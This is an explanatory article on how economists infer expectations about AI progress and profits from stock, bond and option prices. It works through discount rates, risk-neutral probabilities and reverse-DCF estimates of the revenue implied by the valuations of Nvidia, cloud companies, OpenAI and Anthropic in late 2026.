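# What stock and option prices imply about expected AI progress and profits

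## What a share price reveals about expectations

Economists use the prices of shares, options and bonds to infer what investors expect from artificial intelligence. A share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so its price depends partly on how much investors expect the company to earn. In November 2026, two central banks stressed different causes of high share prices. According to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), current valuations rest on very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms. The US Federal Reserve also saw enthusiasm for AI behind high valuations. But it added that the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe bonds was near the bottom of its historical range, as 樊 (2026) reported in *美联储重磅报告* for the Chinese business news service Yicai. High expected profits and a low required return both raise share prices,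 so the price alone does not show which is responsible.

### From cash flow to price

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. The price of one share times the number of shares gives the company's market value, so 10 million shares at $120 each make a company worth $1.2 billion. Owners receive the company's cash flow, which is the money left for them after the company has paid its costs and its investments. An owner who sells early gets the next buyer's price instead, but that buyer is paying for the later cash flow.

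Money that arrives later is worth less today. Investors use a discount rate, the yearly return they require, to convert future cash into its present value, a fair price for that cash today. At a discount rate of 8%, $108 due in one year has a present value of $100, and $100 due in ten years has a present value of about $46.

For shares, the discount rate is the return on safe government debt plus the equity risk premium, which is the extra return investors expect for bearing the risk of shares. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) put the premium well below its historical average in April 2026.

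Nobody can observe this premium directly, so Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, infers it from the level of US share prices. For December 1, 2025 he published five versions, ranging from 3.59% to 5.83% depending on how he measured the cash that companies generate or pay out. Adding the 4.02% Treasury yield he used gives a required return on shares of 7.6% to 9.9%. At the lower rate, $100 due in ten years is worth $48 today, and at the higher rate it is worth $39. A company whose profits lie a decade away would therefore need about 23% more profit at the higher rate to justify the same price. Two analysts who agree about AI could differ by that much on the profit its share price implies.

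The reasoning is also circular, because Damodaran has to assume future cash flows to infer a premium from the price, and an analyst who wants to infer future cash flows from the price has to assume a premium.

A share price is one number that depends on several unknowns, which economists call an identification problem. If a company's payout to shareholders will grow at a constant rate forever, its share price is next year's payout per share divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. With a payout of $4, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $100. It is also worth $100 with a discount rate of 7% and growth of 3%, or with 10% and 6%. The price and payout therefore reveal the gap of four percentage points, but not either rate. The timing of payouts is another unknown. A buyer who requires 8% a year will pay $100 for either a single payment of $147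 in five years or one of $216 in ten.

So many combinations of profits, timing and required return are consistent with the same share price. To get a single answer, the analyst must assume some of these and solve for the rest. The results are price-implied expectations, the future cash flows or probabilities that would make today's price fair under the stated assumptions. Claims of a bubble call for the same caution. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), which evaluates whether AI is in a financial bubble, points out that an AI share may look expensive because the market has mispriced it, or because the analyst's model has left out growth opportunities or misjudged the price of risk.

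### The pricing equation

So far a single discount rate has covered both waiting and risk. The general theory of asset prices treats risk more carefully, and most of the methods in this field lean on it. In words: the price of a share is the average of what it might pay across all possible futures, where each future counts according to its probability and according to how much an extra dollar in that future is worth to investors today. In symbols,

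P = E[M × payoff]

P is today's price. The payoff is the dividend plus the resale price the owner later receives. E is the probability-weighted average across possible futures. M is the stochastic discount factor, which is the value today of one extra dollar in a given future, divided by that future's probability. M is called stochastic because its value varies across futures.

*Consumption-Based Model and Overview*, a standard textbook treatment by Cochrane, derives the equation from one investor's choice. An investor who buys a little more of the share consumes a little less today in the hope of consuming more later. The investor keeps buying until the expected gain in satisfaction equals the loss. Rearranging that condition gives the equation. M is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption later, discounted for impatience, divided by the satisfaction from one more dollar of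 consumption now. Because an extra dollar means more to people who have little, M is higher in futures where investors are poorer.

Cochrane then splits the price in two:

P = E[payoff] / R + cov(M, payoff)

R is one plus the safe interest rate, so the first term is what the share would cost if nobody minded risk. The second term, the covariance, measures whether the payoff tends to be high when M is high. It is negative for most shares, because companies do well when investors are already comfortable, and this lowers the price. The covariance is positive for insurance. A fire policy pays out when the house has burned down and an extra dollar is worth more to the owner, so people buy it for more than it pays out on average.

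If a payoff is uncorrelated with M, its price is the expected payoff discounted at the safe rate, however volatile the payoff is. An analyst could therefore ignore M if the success of AI were like the outcome of a single drug trial, which matters greatly to a few companies but very little to investors as a whole. That is hard to believe of AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* lists reasons why AI cash flows may move with the whole economy: the investment cycle, energy prices, the weight of a few giant technology firms in the market, and expectations about productivity.

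M is very hard to measure. Over the fifty years that Cochrane considers, US shares returned about 9% a year after inflation and Treasury bills about 1%, while consumption barely fluctuated. The simplest version of the theory fits those facts only if investors have a risk-aversion coefficient of 50. By comparison, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) assume a coefficient of two when they translate bond yields into beliefs in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of yields around the release of AI models. Economists call the mismatch the equity premium puzzle. Because of it, nobody can calculate M from a formula with much confidence, and any correction for risk is partly a judgment.

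### One price and three probabilities

A made-up example shows how much that judgment matters. Suppose the interest rate is zero and a share trades today at $120. The share will be worth $300 if AI succeeds and $75 if it does not.

If we ignore M at first and let q be the probability of success, the price should be 300q + 75(1 − q). Setting this equal to 120 gives q = 20%. This is the risk-neutral probability, which comes directly from prices and mixes how likely an outcome is with how much a dollar is valued in it. Equivalently, a ticket that pays $1 if AI succeeds and nothing otherwise would cost 20 cents at these prices, and the opposite ticket would cost 80 cents.

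A ticket that pays a dollar if AI succeeds can be cheap because success is unlikely, or because investors would have little use for the dollar if it happened. To get the real-world probability, which is the one investors actually assign, the analyst has to remove the second effect. The risk-neutral odds of success are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. If a dollar is worth half as much to investors when AI succeeds as when it fails, the real-world odds are twice as high, at 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%. If a dollar is worth twice as much when AI succeeds, the real-world odds are half as high, at 1 to 8, which is a probability of 11%.

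| Value of a dollar if AI succeeds, relative to failure | M if AI succeeds | M if AI fails | Real-world probability of success | Expected payoff | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.6 | 1.2 | 33% | $150 | 25% |
| Equal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% | $120 | 0% |
| Twice | 1.8 | 0.9 | 11% | $100 | −17% |

Every row fits a price of $120 exactly, so we can't tell from the share price which row is correct. In the top row, investors are fairly optimistic and demand a 25% expected return because the share pays off when they are already rich. In the bottom row, they expect to lose money on average but buy anyway, much as people buy insurance. They might do this if they feared that successful AI would displace them. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models this case.

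Changes in price are ambiguous in the same way. If the share rises to $135 on the day a company releases a new model, the risk-neutral probability goes from 20% to about 27%. Investors may have become more confident of success, or their confidence may have stayed at 33% while the relative value of a dollar in the success state rose from 0.5 to 0.73. Andrews and Farboodi avoid this ambiguity by studying government bonds. A safe bond pays the same in every future, so its price depends only on M, whereas a share price can move because of M or expected profits.

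Which probability to use depends on the purpose. Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis used option prices to calculate risk-neutral probabilities for many outcomes, and recommended them to policymakers. In *Market-Based Probabilities*, they count it as an advantage that the figures include how valuable resources will be in each outcome, since a policymaker has to weigh costs in bad times against benefits in good ones. Someone who wants to know whether investors believe in AI needs a probability that excludes that value.

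Prices barely reflect some futures. Andrews and Farboodi note that M may be zero after an existential disaster, since nobody would be left to spend the payoff, and perhaps also in a world so rich that an extra dollar is useless. If we add a 10% chance of extinction to the example and change nothing else, the share falls from $120 to $108, and a bond that promises $100 falls from $100 to $90. The share still costs 1.2 times as much as the bond, so comparing the two would not reveal the extinction risk.

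### Whose expectation it is

"The market expects" is shorthand for the average expectation of investors, weighted by the money they trade. In Cochrane's account, each investor trades until the price matches their own valuation at the margin. Someone with a large fortune can trade much more before reaching that point than someone with small savings, and so moves the price much more.

The expectation implied by a share price can be far from average opinion. Suppose ten people bet on whether AI will succeed. One has $9 million and puts the chance at 10%. The other nine have $1 million between them and each put it at 60%. The average opinion is 55%. If all ten bet according to a standard model of cautious betting (logarithmic utility), a ticket that pays $1 if AI succeeds will trade at 15 cents. A price can therefore imply a belief that no investor holds, since nobody in this example thinks the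 chance is 15%. A researcher with strong views about AI but no money in the market has no weight in that price.

### What prices might show about AI

Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI as AI with a large and sustained impact on living standards, particularly through consumption or existential risk. They contrast this with the more modest belief that AI offers opportunities for profit that may never lead to widespread or lasting prosperity. Share prices might support the claim that AI will earn large profits, that it will sharply raise economic growth, or that it will do so soon.

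An AI company can earn $100 billion a year by taking customers from older firms, with little change in what the economy produces, so large profits do not require fast growth. Growth does not guarantee profits either, because competition can pass most of the value to customers. If AI creates $1 trillion of value a year, shareholders may keep a tenth of it under strong competition, or might keep half under weaker competition. Drawing a conclusion about the economy from a share price therefore requires an estimate of the capture share, the part of AI's total economic value that ends up as profit for shareholders.

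Faster economic growth can even push share prices down. In Cochrane's basic model, people who expect to be richer see less reason to save, so real interest rates rise. With a risk-aversion coefficient of two, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds two points to the interest rate. The share in the earlier example, with a $4 payout, an 8% discount rate and 4% growth, is worth $100. If AI adds one point to growth everywhere, including at this company, the discount rate becomes 10%, growth becomes 5%, and the share is worth $80. If the company's growth instead rises by three points while the economy's rises by one, the share is worth $133. A high price for AI shares is therefore better evidence that investors expect these companies to outgrow the economy than that they expect the economy to boom.

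The claim about speed is the hardest to infer from a price level, because a bigger profit later can support the same price as a smaller one earlier. Price changes on days with news about AI progress help somewhat, but again they could come from a change in either expected profits or M.

Analysts use several methods to infer expectations from prices. A reverse discounted-cash-flow (DCF) valuation starts with the share price and solves for the revenue or growth needed to justify it. Option prices yield a full risk-neutral probability distribution over future prices. Event studies measure how shares and bonds move when an AI company releases a model. Portfolio studies sort firms by AI exposure, meaning how much their value depends on AI, and compare the returns of the most and least exposed.

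## Implied revenue: running a chipmaker's valuation backwards

Nvidia designs the leading chips for training and running AI models, so its share price can be used to infer investors' expectations about AI. Analysts usually value such a company by forecasting its revenue, subtracting costs and investment, and discounting the remaining cash to its value today. A reverse discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis starts with the company's market value and works back to the revenue needed to justify it.

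Alfred Rappaport and Michael Mauboussin turned this into a general method in their 2001 book *Expectations Investing*. They advised investors to start from the price, work out what performance would justify it, and only then ask whether the company is likely to do better or worse. Their analyst takes sales growth, margins and investment needs from published forecasts and solves for how many years that performance would have to last. In calculations about AI, analysts more often fix the number of years and solve for revenue.

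### The short formula

Suppose investors pay V for a whole company and require a yearly return of r. If the company pays them nothing for T years, it has to be worth V(1 + r)^T at the end. Its value at that date will be its yearly profit times some multiple, which analysts call the exit multiple. Profit, in turn, is revenue times the net margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes. Putting these together gives

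Required revenue in year T = V(1 + r)^T / (exit multiple × net margin)

Suppose a company is worth $5 trillion and the discount rate is 10%. To justify that price, it has to be worth $8.05 trillion in five years. If buyers will then pay 25 times profit, it needs a profit of $322 billion, which takes revenue of about $640 billion at a 50% margin. The same $5 trillion price also fits revenue of about $1.34 trillion, if buyers will pay only 15 times profit and the margin is 40%.

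Cash paid to shareholders during the five years reduces the revenue the company needs. If the company pays out $100 billion at the end of each year and shareholders earn 10% a year on that money, they will have $611 billion by the end of year five. The company then has to be worth only $7.44 trillion, and the required revenue in the first case falls from $644 billion to $595 billion.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

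| Input | Starting value (revenue $644bn) | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $5tn | $4tn: $515bn | $6tn: $773bn |
| Discount rate | 10% | 8%: $588bn | 12%: $705bn |
| Years | 5 | 3: $532bn | 10: $1,037bn |
| Exit multiple | 25 | 15: $1,074bn | 35: $460bn |
| Net margin | 50% | 40%: $805bn | 60%: $537bn |
| Cash paid out each year | $0 | – | $100bn: $595bn |

The exit multiple matters most over a five-year period. The discount rate seems to matter little, partly because the comparison changes one input at a time. A higher discount rate also lowers the exit multiple, because buyers in year five will discount the cash they expect after that.

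### What the exit multiple assumes

The constant-growth formula shows how large this effect is. A company that grows at rate g has to reinvest some of its profit, and the fraction it needs is g divided by its return on equity (yearly profit as a percentage of the shareholders' capital in the business). The multiple of profit that buyers should pay is then

Multiple = (1 − g / return on equity) × (1 + g) / (r − g)

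With a return on equity of 64%, roughly Nvidia's average, and a discount rate of 10%, a company that never grows again is worth 10 times its profit. At 4% growth the multiple is about 16, and at 6% it is about 24. So an analyst who assumes an exit multiple of 25 is also assuming growth of about 6% a year forever. If the discount rate rises to 12% while expected growth stays the same, the multiple falls to about 16, and the required revenue in the $5 trillion example rises from the table's $705 billion to about $1.1 trillion.

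No company can outgrow the economy forever, so a multiple of 25 only makes sense if fast growth continues for several years after year five. Past multiples vary so widely that they give little guidance on which one to use. Nvidia traded at 23 times earnings in December 2025, according to Axios' *Everything is coming up roses for the AI trade*, while Cisco, which sold network equipment during the internet boom, traded at 140 times earnings before the dot-com crash.

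Damodaran avoids choosing a multiple by assuming that the company eventually grows in line with the economy. In his slides *Market Cap Thresholds and Breakeven Revenues*, from late 2025, he calculates the revenue Nvidia would need to justify a market value of $5 trillion. Using a 9% discount rate, 4% long-run growth, a 53% net margin and a 64% return on equity, he gets $483 billion. At that revenue, Nvidia would be valued at 19.5 times profit.

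That figure assumes Nvidia already has the revenue. If it needs five years to reach it and pays shareholders 2% of its market value each year, the value has to rise by the remaining 7% a year, and the required revenue becomes $678 billion.

Damodaran then asks whether the required revenue is possible, plausible and probable. By the time of the slides, Nvidia's market value had fallen to $4.3 trillion, which required about $590 billion of revenue by 2030, or growth of about 26% a year. He judged this possible and plausible, but doubted that it was probable because competition would reduce both growth and margins. Tesla, with a net margin of only 5.3%, would need more than $2.2 trillion of revenue, which he considered at the limits of the possible unless robotics and automated driving bring much higher margins.

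A year later, Nvidia's revenue is far ahead of that path. Growth of 26% would have taken it to roughly $235 billion in the first year, but Nvidia took in $212 billion in the two quarters to October 2026 alone. Even so, its market value has fallen below $4.3 trillion.

### Nvidia in December 2026

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on December 4, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*, 2026). They were trading at $139.58 around noon (Faisal, *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%*, 2026). Dividing the company's latest quarterly profit by its earnings per share gives about 24.2 billion shares, so Nvidia was worth roughly $3.4 trillion at that price.

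For the quarter to October 25, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, a net margin of 56%. At that pace it takes in $463 billion a year and earns $261 billion, which puts its market value at only 13 times profit. It also returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter, a rate of $112 billion a year. These accounts warrant caution because Nvidia missed the deadline for its full quarterly filing and disclosed a material weakness in its internal controls, although it said the weakness had caused no errors in its past financial statements (reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *市值一夜蒸发逾1.8万亿，英伟达官宣：推迟提交季度10-Q文件*, 2026).

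Damodaran's 9% discount rate was based on a safe interest rate of about 4%. The ten-year Treasury yield was 5.01% on December 4, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). If investors still want the same extra return for Nvidia's risk, the equivalent discount rate is now 10%.

To earn 10% a year, shareholders who hold Nvidia stock worth $3.4 trillion today need $5.48 trillion by late 2031. Payouts at the current pace would supply $0.69 trillion of that, so Nvidia would have to be worth the other $4.79 trillion. The next table shows combinations of valuation multiple, margin and yearly revenue that would produce that value.

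| Exit multiple | Growth it assumes after 2031 | Profit needed in 2031 | Revenue at 56% margin | Revenue at 40% margin | Revenue at 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | $479bn | $849bn | $1,197bn | $1,597bn |
| 16 | 4% a year | $299bn | $531bn | $748bn | $998bn |
| 25 | about 6% a year | $192bn | $340bn | $479bn | $639bn |

In the middle row, Nvidia needs a yearly profit of $299 billion in 2031, only 15% more than it earns at its current pace. Even that figure may be too high, because Nvidia pays out less than half of its profit. If it paid out all of its current profit every year, it would need to earn $243 billion in 2031, less than it earns now.

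Margins will probably fall somewhat. Nvidia expects a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product) of 71% to 72% next quarter, down from 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its results, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That implies a net margin of about 53% after planned operating expenses, if tax and other items take the same share as last quarter. A drop to 40% would require much stronger competition, or customers with enough bargaining power to force prices down.

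The same summary shows why one quarter's growth is a poor guide to the next five years. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, 12% more than in the last one. But next quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would rise only about 4%. The forecast also leaves out sales of data-centre processors to China.

### From chip sales to software revenue

Companies that buy chips eventually have to recover the cost from their own customers. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used this to work out how much revenue AI software would have to generate to justify Nvidia's share price.

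Todd first asked how far Nvidia's profit would have to rise, relative to other companies' profits, for its share price to look ordinary. Comparing Nvidia with other companies roughly cancels out the general level of the discount rate, as long as Nvidia is about as risky as they are. At Nvidia's margin at the time, the market for AI chips would have had to reach a little over $180 billion a year, or about $200 billion by 2027, to justify the price.

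Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, so Todd added 80% for other hardware and electricity, which raises the total from $200 billion to $360 billion. He then added 40% for the costs of the software company that rents the chips, mostly staff, which brings the total to about $500 billion a year. AI software would need that much revenue for everyone in the chain to break even, and about $800 billion for them to make normal profits. These figures can't be added to Nvidia's sales, because the software revenue pays for the chips.

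Todd assumed that chips last about four years, so $100 billion of chips has to bring in at least $25 billion a year over that time to cover its cost. With that lifetime, software revenue had to reach the required level before 2028.

Finally, most customers value software at more than they pay for it. Todd estimated that the total value to users (the most they would be willing to pay) would have to be several trillion dollars a year, or a few percent of world output. He concluded that investors expected AI to become a very large business, but did not expect it to automate most work within a few years.

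Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, a pace of $430 billion a year. That is more than twice the $200 billion Todd had inferred for the whole chip market, and sales passed his figure sooner than he had expected. For the years in between, he had assumed that sales would grow by about 35% a year, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the latest year.

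This outcome shows that the revenue implied by a share price can be a poor forecast, even over two or three years. It doesn't mean the method failed, because the 2024 price was an average over many possible futures, some much worse for Nvidia. One good outcome can't show whether investors misjudged the odds.

Software revenue is harder to check. With Todd's percentages, chip purchases of $430 billion a year lead to a cost of about $1.08 trillion a year once four years of purchases are in use. Covering the cost of just one year's purchases takes about $270 billion a year in revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to The Brussels Times.

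The comparison is rough. OpenAI is only one seller of AI software, and some of the chips improve advertising and search, whose revenue isn't counted as AI revenue. Nvidia's data-centre sales also include networking equipment, which may be counted twice in Todd's 80%. But the gap is wide enough to matter for Nvidia's valuation. Its customers are buying chips before earning the revenue meant to pay for them, so its current sales are evidence of what those customers expect, but only weak evidence of what AI's users will pay. If the software revenue does not arrive, orders will fall. This risk makes a low exit multiple easier to understand, even for a company whose revenue has just doubled.

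### Can a price imply revenue at all?

One critic told Todd that nobody can derive revenue from a share price, and that he should have said his figures were consistent with the price. Todd largely accepted the point about wording. He replied that a price reflects the present value of future profits, so an analyst must assume a margin to infer revenue from it. But he thought his broad conclusion would hold under reasonable changes to the assumptions.

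The critic is right about the logic, because all nine revenue figures in the Nvidia table, from $340 billion to $1.6 trillion, fit the same market value. But some are much harder to believe than others, and evidence other than the share price can narrow the range.

For the lowest figure to be right, revenue would have to fall by about a quarter over the next five years, and investors would then have to value Nvidia as though it could grow by 6% a year forever. They seem unlikely to pay so much for a business that had just been shrinking. For the highest figure to be right, revenue would have to grow by 28% a year until 2031 and then stop growing completely. That could happen if the world finished building its data centres around then, but the timing would have to be rather exact.

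As another check, Nvidia itself expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). The last three quarters of the current year should bring in $342 billion, including the $130 billion forecast. Growth of 75% on those three quarters gives about $600 billion, and the full-year figure would be higher. Nvidia would therefore pass the $531 billion in the middle row more than three years early.

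Management has an interest in sounding confident, and investors were more cautious even when the shares were rising. The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026) reported that in August Nvidia forecast growth of 70% for the same year, while analysts expected 45%. Still, suppose that revenue reaches $600 billion and then stays flat until 2031. With a 56% margin, an exit multiple of 16 and payouts at the current pace, someone who bought the shares at a market value of $3.4 trillion would earn about 12.5% a year.

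So if investors are content with a 10% return, they must expect something worse than this. They may doubt the forecast, expect sales to fall back after a peak, or expect competition to cut the margin. If they believe the forecast and expect the sales and margin to last, they must be demanding a return well above 10%. Either way, the $3.4 trillion valuation is hard to read as a bet that Nvidia's sales will keep growing rapidly into the 2030s at today's margins.

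Like the 15-cent bet on AI's success earlier, the implied revenue may be a figure that almost nobody expects. The $531 billion in the middle row could be the average of a 50% chance of $959 billion and a 50% chance of $102 billion. The market value would be the same if payouts, margin and multiple stayed the same.

Nvidia's stock price sometimes moves for reasons that have little to do with demand for AI. The company was worth close to $6 trillion in early October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after revelations about his relationships, including one with a woman alleged to have had ties to Chinese intelligence. By November 20 Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and the company's value rose back to about $4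 trillion in a day, as Hong (2026) reported in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*.

With a multiple of 16 and a 56% margin, that one day's trading raised the revenue required in 2031 from $459 billion to $638 billion. The world's need for AI chips is very unlikely to have grown by 39% over a weekend. Investors probably changed their minds about how well Nvidia would be run or how risky it was to own, but the formula attributes the whole change to revenue.

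## Implied revenue for cloud companies and AI developers

Data-centre products bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue, so an analyst can treat almost all of its market value as a bet on AI. Hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet) also own shops, office software, search engines and advertising businesses. An analyst has to subtract the value of these other businesses before estimating how much AI revenue would justify the share price.

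AI developers, which train and sell access to the most advanced models, have little non-AI business to subtract from their valuations. But OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are not yet steadily profitable, so their implied revenue depends heavily on guesses about their future margins and how much money they will have to raise before reaching that point.

### Removing the rest of a cloud company

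Nobody trades the AI part of a hyperscaler separately. Its value is whatever remains after the analyst subtracts an estimate for everything else.

Suppose a cloud company is worth $3 trillion, and its older businesses earn between $90 billion and $110 billion a year. The analyst also has to choose a multiple for those profits. In *AI*, an analysis for RBC Wealth Management, Wu (2026) found that a broad basket of technology and AI shares traded at about 20 times expected earnings in August 2026, compared with an average of 24.5 since 2015. The table combines the lower profit with the lower multiple, and the higher profit with the higher one.

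| | Low estimate of older businesses | High estimate of older businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | $90bn | $110bn |
| Multiple | 20 | 24.5 |
| Value of older businesses | $1.80tn | $2.70tn |
| Value left for AI | $1.20tn | $0.30tn |
| AI revenue needed in 2030 | $351bn | $89bn |

The last row applies the formula from the Nvidia example, with a 10% discount rate, four years, an exit multiple of 20 and a net margin of 25%. Using the high estimate for the older businesses, which is 50% above the low one, cuts the implied AI revenue by three quarters. The market value is fixed, so every extra dollar assigned to the older businesses is subtracted from the AI part. An error in valuing the older businesses matters more when the AI part is smaller. If AI made up a tenth of the company's value, a 10% error in the rest would change the AI estimate by 90%.

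Both estimates are also open to challenge. Wu's basket includes Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, so its multiple already reflects hopes for AI. An analyst who applies it to the older businesses will subtract some AI value by mistake. Profits are hard to divide between AI and the older businesses. When AI makes advertisements more effective, the company reports the extra sales as advertising revenue. If chatbots draw people away from search engines, the search business is worth less than its current profit suggests, and the AI part must be worth more to explain the same share price.

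Part of a hyperscaler's AI value comes from the value of an AI developer. Google and Microsoft both bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to its amended S-1, the filing US companies make before listing their shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If Anthropic's customers stopped paying, Google would lose on both its Anthropic shares and its cloud contract. Adding Google's implied AI revenue to Anthropic's would count some customer spending twice.

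### What a headline valuation measures

OpenAI is still a private company. Its latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, which is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. That price came from the sale of just 0.9% of the company for $11 billion, and OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). Investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round with the investment firm Coatue, and some other investors cut back their commitments (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026).

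Investors who think a listed company is overpriced can short its shares, which pushes the price down. In a private round they usually just don't invest, so the price mostly reflects the views of those most willing to buy. Their absence still affects the price somewhat, as OpenAI's lower valuation shows.

New investors in a private company may also get protections that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the right to recover their money first if the company is sold cheaply. These protections can make the company's headline valuation too high. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, including 10 million that it has just sold for $100 each, so its headline valuation is $10 billion. There is a 50% chance that it will be worth $14 billion, or $140 a share. Otherwise it will be worth $600 million, and the new investors will take all of it, or $60 a share. A new share is then worth $100 on average,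 but an ordinary share is worth only $70. The whole company is worth $7.3 billion, so the headline figure is 37% too high.

In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used legal filings to value each class of shares at 135 US companies with headline valuations above $1 billion, and found that the headline figures were on average 48% above fair value. If OpenAI's newest shares carry similar protections, the company is worth less than $1.25 trillion, but nobody can calculate how much less without knowing the terms.

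Anthropic's valuation now comes from the stock market. In May 2026 it raised private money at a valuation of $965 billion. On November 19 it listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share, and the shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI plans to list in 2027.

Reports of Anthropic's value differed widely even after its shares had a public price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) valued the company at more than $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50. About an hour later, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed $1.27 trillion at $96. The fall in price explains only a small part of the gap. The higher value implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13 billion, probably because the larger count includes options and other rights that holders have not yet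 turned into shares. The larger count is better for estimating implied revenue, since those holders will eventually have a claim on the profits too.

Anthropic's shares traded above $110 by December 1, up from roughly $82 a week earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At $110 a share, Anthropic's 18 billion shares are worth about $2 trillion. The price rose as Anthropic joined large-company stock indexes, and funds that track an index have to buy the stocks in it at any price. Anthropic sold only about 6% of its shares to the public in the listing, so this buying may have moved the price a lot without any change in what investors expect from AI.

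### The revenue each valuation needs by 2030

For companies that pay their staff partly in new shares, the formula must also account for dilution, the reduction in the fraction of the company that each existing share represents. If investors want a return of 10% a year and the number of shares grows by 2% a year, the company's total value has to grow by 12.2% a year.

A company that loses money also has to raise more, and its new investors will want a return too. *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, April 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI would need another $115 billion to $218 billion through 2029. The table uses the lower figure with the favourable assumptions and the higher figure with the demanding ones, and treats the money as arriving two years from now. It assumes that Anthropic needs no new capital before 2030.

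| | Favourable assumptions | Demanding assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Required return | 10% | 12% |
| Yearly dilution from staff shares | 2% | 6% |
| Exit multiple | 30 | 20 |
| Net margin in 2030 | 30% | 20% |
| OpenAI revenue in 2030, at $1.25tn | $220bn | $621bn |
| The same, with new capital | $236bn | $698bn |
| Anthropic revenue in 2030, at $2tn | $352bn | $993bn |

Before any new capital, the demanding assumptions require 2.8 times as much revenue as the favourable ones. The lower exit multiple and the lower margin each raise the required revenue by 50%, dilution by 17%, and the higher required return by 7%.

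Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue at $80 billion at the end of October, compared with about $50 billion for OpenAI. Both companies are therefore worth 25 times their annualized revenue. If they raise no new capital, both need to grow 45% a year over the next four years under the favourable assumptions, or 88% a year under the demanding ones.

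Oddly, investors pay the same for a dollar of revenue at OpenAI as at Anthropic. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter on revenue of about $10 billion, and its annualized revenue has not grown for two months (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Anthropic nearly broke even. Investors may expect OpenAI's much larger consumer business to become profitable later, especially through advertising. OpenAI's valuation is also weaker evidence than Anthropic's share price, because it comes from a small private sale that may include protections.

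The revenue figures need care because an annualized figure projects a short period over a whole year, and OpenAI's also rests partly on predictions of how much customers will use its products. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) says the company reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue amounts to $40 billion a year. From that level, it would need to grow 53% a year to reach even the $220 billion in the table.

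Gee reported in April that OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 billion for 2030, slightly less than the most favourable figure in the table. Gee also described work by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan, who compared the forecast with the history of US public companies. The forecast required growth of about 73% a year for five years, which none of the companies that started with more than $6.5 billion of revenue had achieved.

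This history is a reason for doubt, but Anthropic has already grown faster than would have seemed possible. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times that of a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still far faster than any path in the table. It is less clear how long such growth can last once revenue reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

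When Anthropic was worth $965 billion, half its current value, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that this valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. At the same valuation, the assumptions in the table give required revenue of $170 billion to $479 billion, so PitchBook's estimate is towards the upper end of that range.

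The two developers also compete for many of the same customers. If only one of them could succeed, and each was equally likely to, the winner would need about twice the revenue shown in the table.

### Margins, chips and fixed bills

Every margin in the table is well above what either company earns today. In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The loss included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of 8.5% of revenue. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts. These cost much more than its long-term contracts, so its margin should improve as it replaces the short-term ones.

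Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 doesn't help in judging its margin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from notes that holders could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's value rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, even though the company was generating cash at the time.

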